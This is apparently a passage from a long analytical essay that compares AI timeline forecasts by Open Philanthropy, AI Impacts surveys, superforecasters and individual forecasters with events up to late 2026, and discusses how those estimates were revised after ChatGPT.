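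An organisation's published documents record only some of what its staff believe. According to a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Open Philanthropy funded, the funder's long reports usually took more than a year, including a slow final round of expert review. The published dates could therefore lag behind what staff thought. Review also favours conclusions that a writer can defend step by step over hunches, including those that later prove right.

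### What people remembered

The former CHAI researcher, who had some non-public knowledge of Open Philanthropy, accepted much of Yudkowsky's description. The researcher thought that if one had to attribute beliefs to the organisation around 2020, a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin would be reasonable, although this left out a great deal of detail. This recollection deserves more weight than most because the researcher thought Open Philanthropy had done very well and was conceding a point to its critic.

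Others recalled shorter timelines. Shlegeris said that many staff had medians of less than 30 years. MacAskill recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff had expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and his impression was that people around the funder generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report. These accounts are compatible with the CHAI researcher's, because an organisation can publish one median while many of its staff hold earlier ones. Neither commenter named the people who held these views or said how many there were.

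One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that speaking openly would convince other people that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous.

If others reasoned the same way, the public record would skew toward later dates, because people who expected transformative AI early had a reason to stay silent that others lacked. The account is weak evidence of how often this happened, because it is one person's memory of an event whose speakers and details remain secret. Another reader suggested that people could in future publish a hash of a forecast, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it but can later be used to prove that nobody has changed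 it.

These secret forecasts were not necessarily more accurate than public ones. MacAskill thought the researchers who argued in 2017 for a five-year timeline were right about the importance of larger models, but that their date was far too early.

Open Philanthropy published Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, which had an earlier median, two months after ChatGPT came out. Someone who had done much of the engineering for the report said that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features and responding to feedback, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT's release. This account matters because a cynic might otherwise suspect that the funder had held the report back until predicting early dates was respectable. Of the recollections, it is the easiest to test, because dated copies of the spreadsheet could confirm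 it.

The former CHAI researcher added that a slow bureaucracy could hardly have noticed the change of mood, reversed its policy and polished a long report within two months. This is a good argument against the suspicion of suppression. It shows that Open Philanthropy was paying for research that pointed to earlier dates, but not that the organization had begun using those dates to guide its grants.

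Shlegeris had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money funded work aimed at futures with earlier AI and greater danger than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought they could make more difference in those futures. Karnofsky recalled spending considerable time between 2016 and 2022 on what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. Both accounts fit the 2016 statement. Counting the grants meant for each kind of future would provide much stronger evidence, although many projects would be hard to assign because they would be useful in several futures.

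Karnofsky also argued that good decisions do not require good forecasts. A trader can decide whether to buy a share, and how to limit the risk, without working out a full probability distribution for its price. In his view, a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action. He thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, because many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some wanted the funder to spend as fast as it could. This is a reasonable defence of the strategy, but it also supports part of Yudkowsky's point, because by his account the people with the shortest timelines had asked for a different policy and did not get it.

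Yudkowsky doubted that aiming at early dates was enough. He thought that a funder who tells applicants that disaster is probably distant and unlikely, but worth a few papers just in case, will attract people who are comfortable with that attitude, and that those who depend on the money will learn what not to say. The former CHAI researcher remembered the opposite problem. Someone from Open Philanthropy had refused to reveal a belief because the funder did not want its grantees to adopt its opinions, which the researcher found frustrating. Yudkowsky's memory of staff openly telling him which views to address could still be accurate, since different employees may have behaved differently. Applicants could also learn what the funder thought by reading Cotra's report.

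Hindsight may have affected all of these memories. By December 2025, having expected an early date was something to be proud of, which gave people a reason to remember their own side as having expected one. People who had confidently expected late dates had less reason to join the discussion.

Yudkowsky's past forecast is also hard to determine. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, but he said at the time that the bet was not very serious. One commenter used the bet and a joking post from December 2022 to infer a median of 2028 to 2030. Yudkowsky replied that it was better to say "I don't know" than to publish many wrong claims, and that he had called Cotra's dates too late only because people pressed him for a direction. His reply is consistent with his 2021 critique, but it does not provide a dated median to compare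 with Cotra's.

### The 2023 essay contest

Outsiders can check one piece of Yudkowsky's evidence, his claim that Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views and predictably gave all the money to arguments for later dates and lower risk. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 submissions.

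| Prize | Winning essay | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH* | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | Risk |
| $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | Risk |
| $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Risk |
| $25,000 | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | Risk |
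| $25,000 | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | Risk |

Judging by the titles, only the essay on markets was mainly about dates. It points towards later dates and received $50,000 of the $225,000. Three of the five essays on risk appear to argue against a particular danger or a reason for expecting one, and the titles of the other two do not show which side they take. No title suggests an argument for earlier AI or greater danger. The list therefore fits Yudkowsky's description of the contest's general direction, but most of the money went to essays about risk rather than timelines.

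Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 superforecasters' tournament, calling the report "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview." The superforecasters had given later dates and lower risks than most of the experts. Counting this prize, $125,000 of the $300,000 went to work that favoured later dates.

The judges said they did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected. They also thought a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. Whether their choices show bias depends on the 129 losing entries. If few good essays argued for earlier dates, even impartial judges would have chosen similar winners. Open Philanthropy's dates were earlier than most people's, so its call for challenges may have attracted more entrants who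 thought the organization was too alarmed than too calm.

The contest also opened in March 2023, so by Yudkowsky's own rule the judges' opinions should not count as evidence of what Open Philanthropy believed before ChatGPT. He used the result to illustrate a funder's lasting habit of welcoming criticism only from the more cautious side. He also thought the superforecasters might have sensed which kind of disagreement the funder wanted to hear.

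The funding record offers little support for this. Open Philanthropy did not specifically fund the tournament, which ended in October 2022. It did not recommend its $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research until that December. Another commenter pointed out that forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have moved towards its views, but the superforecasters expected much slower progress than its staff did. Yudkowsky replied that he should give somewhat more weight to the simpler explanation that the superforecasters had honestly reported their beliefs and had been even worse at forecasting AI than Open Philanthropy.

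## How the forecasts compare with events so far

In December 2026 the world economy was still growing by a few per cent a year, so TAI, defined as a tenfold rise in that rate, had not arrived. This hardly tests forecasts with medians of 2040, 2050 or 2060, because they all gave TAI only a small chance of coming so soon. The 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2025, and the year passed without machines that could do every task. This is also weak evidence of the survey's accuracy, because events correctly given a 10% chance fail to happen nine times out of ten.

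The same groups also forecast nearer-term developments, such as when AI would be able to do particular tasks, what training would cost and how models would score on tests. The outcomes of many of those forecasts are now known.

### Dated tasks in the surveys

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked when each of 32 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Later rounds repeated the tasks, and the 2023 round added seven more, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The table gives the dates when the forecast probability reaches 50%, counted from the year of the survey, for eight of these tasks and for truck driving, which the survey asked about separately as an occupation.

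| Task | 50% date | What happened | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win at top-level poker | 2020 (2016 survey) | A program beat leading players in July 2019 | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 (2016 survey) | No robot could do it by then | Late |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 (2016 survey) | Language models could do it by about 2023 | About on time |
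| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 (2016 survey) | A program did so in March 2020 | Five years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 (2016 survey) | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 | About three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 (2016 survey) | – | Not yet due |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 (2016 survey), 2034 (2019 survey) | – | Not yet due |
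| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 (2016 survey), 2045 (2023 survey) | AI solved many open problems in autumn 2026 | Decades early, at least for the proofs |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023 survey) | AI and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | About 24 years early |

The last row is the most striking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of specialists in the proof checker Lean confirmed the result the next day. In October 2023, researchers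 had given AI an even chance of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years, and the proof came three years later.

Grace and colleagues set a stricter test than this summary suggests, asking about a system that could take a list of such problems and solve one "without more input from humans." According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered the search towards certain approaches, although he said that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. The proof may therefore not meet the survey's definition. But the list also included less famous problems, and AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing ones since September. Removing the remaining human input seems unlikely to take another two decades.

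The task about publishable theorems has a similar catch, because it includes choosing which theorems to prove, and people had posed the problems that AI solved in 2026. The proofs came more than thirty years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey. Mathematicians were also surprised. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see even that settled in his lifetime.

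A median forecast of 27 years still leaves some chance of success within three years. If the forecaster thinks success is equally likely in every coming year, that chance is about 7%. Among dozens of tasks, AI should succeed at a few that early even if the forecasts are good.

The size of a miss also depends on how the survey team combined the answers. For Atari games, averaging everyone's probabilities in the 2016 survey gives 2025, but Zhang and colleagues got 2033 from the same answers by taking the median parameters. The forecast was therefore either five or thirteen years too late. For the best-selling novel, the two methods give 2049 and 2059.

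Researchers surveyed in 2019 had partly corrected the earlier error about mathematics. Their date for AI producing publishable theorems was 12 years earlier than the 2016 group's, and their date for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, was 29 years earlier. They anticipated progress in games less well. They gave AI a 50% chance of achieving the Atari task by 2024, but five or six months after they answered, DeepMind announced a program that had achieved it.

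The 2022 survey, the last before ChatGPT, covered the 32 original tasks again. Its forecast dates were on average only one year later than those in the 2023 survey, so researchers' views on most of these tasks changed little from just before ChatGPT's release to a year after it.

### Counting the tasks that arrived

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored all 32 tasks on the list as of February 2023, rather than picking ones that made researchers look too cautious or too bold. The forecasts implied that about nine tasks would have become feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten had. Some of the judgements were close, and his 90% range was 7 to 15. AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

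Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. Multiplying or dividing all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, so on average they had the pace about right. When he shuffled the dates randomly among the tasks, the score was 0.31.

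The researchers' score of 0.19 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.22 they would have received by giving every task the same 28% chance, which also adds up to nine successes. Most of their success came from getting the overall number right, and only a little from knowing which tasks would come first. Levermore's method probably understates their skill somewhat, because it rounds probabilities down to the nearest point that respondents gave.

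Zhang and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting only results that somebody had achieved and published. The 2016 answers implied that about four of the tracked tasks would meet this standard by January 2022, and two did. With so few tasks, the shortfall could easily be due to chance. The two counts use different standards and dates, and language models improved a great deal between January 2022 and February 2023. Neither count shows that the 2016 researchers' forecasts for the next six years were generally too late.

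Levermore scored only the respondents who estimated how many years each milestone would take. The others estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the first of those periods ended in mid-2026. This second group was often more sceptical. For a song good enough to reach the American top 40, the first group gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, while the second gave a median chance of 27.5% within ten years. Scoring the second group's answers would show whether its forecasts were less accurate.

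### The cost of the largest training run

Cotra's 2020 model assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of $35 million for 2024. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the same figures, and adds that Cotra also had a conservative estimate of $300 million and became less confident in the billion-dollar run in 2022. Hadshar reports in a related comparison that the tournament's experts expected $60 million.

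The actual cost was much closer to Cotra's figure. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. Epoch based this on an estimated 246 million hours of chip time at a rental price of roughly $2 an hour, and got the same total using the chips' purchase price. The chip-time estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be quite different. On these figures, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of two and the superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of 14, although their deadline was a year earlier.

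The extra year does not explain the superforecasters' error, because Epoch AI put the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at about $60 million, already above their forecast for 2024. The superforecasters also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, which implies that the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. Grok 4 passed that amount in 2025.

Even by July 2026, no published estimate of a training run's cost had reached the $1 billion that Cotra forecast. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data, put the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier projected that runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Cotra had expected that the developer of the largest run would not release the model, and that the run would cost two to eight times as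 much as the largest public one. If that was true in 2025, her forecast was correct or even too low, but outsiders cannot check.

AI companies' total spending is a poor substitute for this figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but that covers serving customers and running experiments as well as training. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, which Epoch AI estimates was a tenth of the company's spending on computation for research and development.

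The superforecasters' reasons were defensible at the time. A 2018 OpenAI analysis had found that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. One team calculated that if this had continued, the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years. Teams also pointed to cost-cutting at technology companies and to DeepMind's finding that very large models would need more text than developers had. Several teams started from current costs and added a modest increase, while those who expected more spending considered what companies could afford and what the results might be worth to them.

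### Olympiad gold and the tournament's other questions

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the median odds from the 2022 tournament for this result and for the scores language models reached on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

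| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of the four results unlikely, but the experts' odds on each were between two and four times higher than the superforecasters'. The results had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they amount to little more than one surprise. The odds on a single question are therefore a fairer measure of the experts' advantage than the probability of all four results together, which would be about 65 times higher for the experts if the results were independent.

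Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also given odds on AI winning olympiad gold by 2025, in a public exchange that Christiano wrote up in early 2022. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Somebody who had been evenly split between them should therefore now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one. The result is weaker evidence about their wider dispute over whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, because either could have led to an early gold.

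The tournament's overall scores differ greatly from its AI results. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the full report from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

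Two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and forecasters who expect little change score well on such questions. Expecting little change would have produced poor forecasts about AI, so a superforecaster's good overall score is weak support for their AI forecasts.

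Participants expected green technology to progress faster than it did, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had been closer than the superforecasters on AI but were further off here. Their AI forecasts may have been better because they knew more about AI, or because they expected faster progress in every technology.

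### Whether the long-range medians were too late

People who were too slow about the olympiad may also have been too slow about TAI, but that conclusion is safest when they calculated the long-range date from the near-term forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow slowly. Their figures also moved the date from 2036 to 2065 in the Direct Approach, a 2023 Epoch AI model that estimates the necessary computation from the performance of language models. Anyone who reached a late date by assuming that spending would grow this slowly should now move it earlier by decades.

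The superforecasters did not base their dates on Cotra's model, which gave about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 when run with their inputs. Asked directly, they gave 3.8%. Most of their doubt must have come from something other than those inputs, so a better spending forecast would not have removed it. One accurate input also does not guarantee an accurate date. Cotra's spending forecast was within a factor of two, but the Astral Codex Ten retrospective found that Cotra still underestimated how fast effective computation would grow.

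For people who did not use a model, the inference needs a shared cause, such as a general tendency to underestimate AI. The four tournament results suggest such a tendency, but the 2016 task forecasts do not, since machines could do about as many of the tasks by 2023 as researchers expected. Applying the error from mathematics to the long-range dates would not correct them either. The Riemann hypothesis took about a ninth of the forecast time. Shortening the 2022 survey's 37-year horizon for HLMI in the same proportion would have put HLMI in late 2026, and machines still cannot do every task that people do.

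Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks also had little connection to their forecasts for human-level AI. In the 2019 survey, people who expected particular tasks early did not reliably expect human-level AI early. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks moved by only one year on average. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on their task forecasts, the two should have moved by more similar amounts. Errors in the task forecasts therefore need not have caused errors in the HLMI forecasts, though the HLMI forecasts could still be wrong for other reasons.

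The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. But the test compares individuals with one another, so if nearly everyone underestimated AI, it might find no correlation even though the whole group's dates were too late. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI, so the test could easily miss a connection that exists only for the AI questions.

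HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. In 2023, researchers put the famous mathematics problem last of the 39 tasks, at 27 years, and publishable theorems second to last, at 22. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years. By that ordering, mathematics was one of the main obstacles to HLMI, so its early arrival is a good reason to bring the date forward. But it also shows that the ordering was poor, and physical work such as wiring or folding laundry could now turn out to be the slowest. The case for an earlier date is therefore stronger for milestones that AI can reach on a computer, such as automating mathematics or programming, than for HLMI.

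Recent progress is weaker evidence for TAI than for AGI, because TAI also requires the economy to change. Hadshar reports that in the tournament's follow-up survey, the superforecasters' medians for 2070 were 13% for AGI and 3.8% for TAI, defined there as economic growth of more than 15% in a year. If such growth can come only after AGI, these medians imply roughly a 29% chance of TAI by 2070 given AGI by then. If recent progress persuaded the superforecasters to raise their AGI estimate to 90%, and the 29% stayed the same, their TAI estimate would still be only 26%. The AI experts' medians were 20% for AGI and 15% for TAI, so raising their AGI estimate to 90% in the same way would raise their TAI estimate to about 68%.

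These figures are rough, because they combine medians from different people and because an earlier AGI would leave more time before 2070 for growth to speed up. But they show that someone could accept all of AI's results in mathematics and still expect TAI late, because they doubt that capable machines would make the economy grow so fast. AI's test results so far don't refute that doubt. The tournament's only results on building things at scale, hydrogen production and carbon capture, slightly support it, since both progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. But these are only two cases, and neither industry had AI that could do its engineers' work.

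## How the estimates were revised after ChatGPT

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out, AI Impacts ran its survey of AI researchers for the third time. Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses, almost four times as many as in 2022. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, that date had moved by only one year.

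### Two more rounds of the researcher survey

A fourth round followed in December 2024, but its results did not come out until September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new 50% dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
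| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | – | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' near-term and long-range forecasts shortened by similar proportions. The wait for a 10% chance of HLMI fell from seven years to four, and the wait for a 50% chance fell from 37 years to 24. For FAOL, the waits fell from 28 years to 14 and from 142 to 93. All four shrank by between a third and a half. The 10% date for HLMI moved only two years because the wait was already short.

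The band around the combined HLMI curve also became narrower because more people answered the question, 1,714 in 2023 compared with 461 in 2022. The precision of an average grows with the square root of the number of people, so the band should be about half as wide even if opinions are just as scattered. If individual dates have a standard deviation of 60 years in both surveys, the standard error of their average is 2.8 years with 461 people and 1.4 years with 1,714. In 2023 some respondents still expected HLMI within a few years and others in several centuries.

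The form of the question cannot explain the shift. People who answer in probabilities usually give later dates, yet in 2023 their 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away, compared with 37 years in 2022 for both forms of the question combined. The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL also moved in the same direction in 2023 and again in 2024, after moving in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022.

The 2024 sample is weaker in its response rate, which fell to 10% from 17% in 2022. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Those researchers see new systems first, so including more of them might have produced an earlier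 date, although they also have reasons to be optimistic about their employers' work.

The 2024 respondents also answered before AI's mathematical successes of 2025 and 2026, so even the newest AI Impacts estimate does not reflect the results that surprised forecasters most. The survey team still cannot explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL estimates, which shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024.

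### Samotsvety and Metaculus

The Samotsvety forecasting team met on 21 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, because Epoch AI had asked for an update. Eight members gave AGI an average chance of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

In September 2022, Samotsvety put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%. A straight line between its 2023 estimates for 2030 and 2050 gives just over 50% by the same date, late 2042. Samotsvety (2023) described the older figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which understates the change.

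However, the team had also changed its definition of AGI. In 2022 it meant AI that could do any human job cheaply or transform the world to a comparable degree. In 2023 it meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. Imitating such a person in conversation is probably easier than doing every job. But members were supposed to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its wording, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new definition.

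The team said it revised its estimates partly because members had spent time using the newest systems, had seen products that other people built on them, and knew that Microsoft was discussing investing billions of dollars more in OpenAI. The team had also changed its method. Some members still gave substantial weight to base-rate methods such as Laplace's formula, but the group as a whole relied more on imagining how progress would go year by year and what might interrupt it, such as a war over Taiwan. Such a change can make a forecast much earlier even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

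At the end of October 2022, the median forecast for the harder AGI question on Metaculus was 2040. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the median at 2033 in February 2026, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. The 2033 and 2029 dates were both two years later than they had been a year before, when the median was about 2031.

The reversal moved the median date two years later in one year, which is more than the passage of time alone would usually produce. The expected wait grew from about six years to about seven, still much shorter than the wait of more than 17 years in October 2022.

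Metaculus users still had to forecast when AI would meet the same written criteria, but those criteria were a poor match for the progress of these years. 80,000 Hours considers them too strict because they require general robotic skills, which have lagged, and too loose because they do not require long independent projects or original scientific insight. A forecaster could therefore have moved the date later because robotics advanced more slowly than expected, while expecting AI to automate office work sooner than before.

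### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began a regular survey of AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts in the first three rounds spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The 2016 AI Impacts survey took about 12 minutes.

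The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

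The 2050 date is conditional, so it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches such agreement this century. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines median answers that may come from different people.)

The panel's definition also differs from those of 2022. An AGI system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. For this question, AGI arrives only when most of the panel agrees that it has, which could be years after a company builds the system.

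In some ways this is easier than HLMI, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the panel's overall median is about 2057, roughly fifteen years later than the 2042 estimate AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2024. Waiting for a product and for a majority to recognise it could explain some of the gap. The rest probably comes from asking different people, who had more time to think and had to consider a detailed definition.

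The closest question from 2022 was the one about Nick Bostrom's judgement, on which superforecasters gave 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The panel's superforecasters gave about 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. If the two questions were equivalent, superforecasters would have roughly doubled their probability for mid-century while hardly changing it for 2100.

The apparent revision between 2022 and 2026 should be interpreted cautiously, because changing the question moved superforecasters' answers by a larger amount. In the survey that followed the 2022 tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under a definition based on replacing human labour.

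In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the AI experts', but in 2026 their conditional date was three years earlier than the experts'. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, so the reversal is partly due to a change in who counts as an expert. But superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

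The panel's answers to another question measure change more cleanly, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered it in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture is at level 9 (a technology of the millennium). The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

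These averages don't show how individual answers changed. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

This is also the panel's closest question to a forecast of TAI, which Karnofsky had compared to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In 2026, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI would be at level 9 or above by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. A technology could reach that level without making economic growth ten times faster, so these figures are not forecasts of TAI as Cotra defined it. But they show that many forecasters who expected agreed AGI around mid-century still saw a substantial chance of enormous change before 2040.

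### Individuals who moved earlier and later

In the written dialogue *AI Timelines* (2023), Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) each estimated how long it would take before AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their median estimates were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

The table sets these forecasts beside earlier and later ones. The events differ, so only large changes mean much.

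| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | August 2020 | 2035 | Human-level AGI |
| | 2023 | 2027 | 99% of remote jobs |
| | April 2025 | 2028 | AGI, not precisely defined |
| | August 2025 | 2029 | The same |
| | 2026 | 2030 | As good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | TAI |
| | August 2022 | 2040 | TAI |
| | 2023 | 2036 | 99% of remote jobs |
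| Erdil | 2023 | 2063 | 99% of remote jobs |
| | About 2025 | 2045 | All remote work |
| | November 2026 | 2040 | Full automation |
| Ord | 2017 | 2034 | AGI, not defined |
| | 2026 | 2038 | TAI, by his own definition |

In 2020, Cotra had treated language models trained on short tasks, with some further engineering, as one of several possible routes to TAI. By 2023 this seemed to her the default route, and she no longer thought a long phase of training a model to learn would probably be necessary. She said in the dialogue that this had changed her mind most. She moved her date earlier even though the useful products she had expected by 2021 had appeared only in 2023.

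Cotra also named people whose 2020 views now seemed more accurate than hers, including Kokotajlo and Karnofsky. Karnofsky's inclusion is surprising because the median he published in 2021 was later than hers. She was judging views on both how developers would build TAI and how fast progress would be, so she may have been thinking mainly of the first in his case.

Kokotajlo has moved his dates later since 2023. He had already conceded in the dialogue that AI companies were slower and less determined than he had assumed, which he thought would add a few years. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), he moved his date from 2028 to 2029 because of better models of the timeline and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In July 2025, Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster with early dates, raised his median estimate of the time until AI could automate 95% of remote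 jobs from about three years to about four.

Erdil moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that models like Tom Davidson's, which forecast AI from growth in computation, captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would roughly agree with Cotra; if not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. For illustration, if the chance of AGI within 40 years were 85% in the first case and 15% in the second, weighting the cases equally would give a 50% chance overall, and so a median 40 years away.

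For someone who reasons this way, continued progress from larger training runs makes the first possibility more likely and the median date earlier. Erdil's later forecasts fit that pattern. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

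In 2017, Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2034, which was 17 years away. By 2026 his median had moved to 2038, but that was only 12 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

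Ord argues that a forecast should be this wide because well-informed people still disagree, and anyone with a narrow range must be confident that most of the others are wrong. Individual forecasts are often wide too. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of success by then, and he put 10% on dates after 2050.

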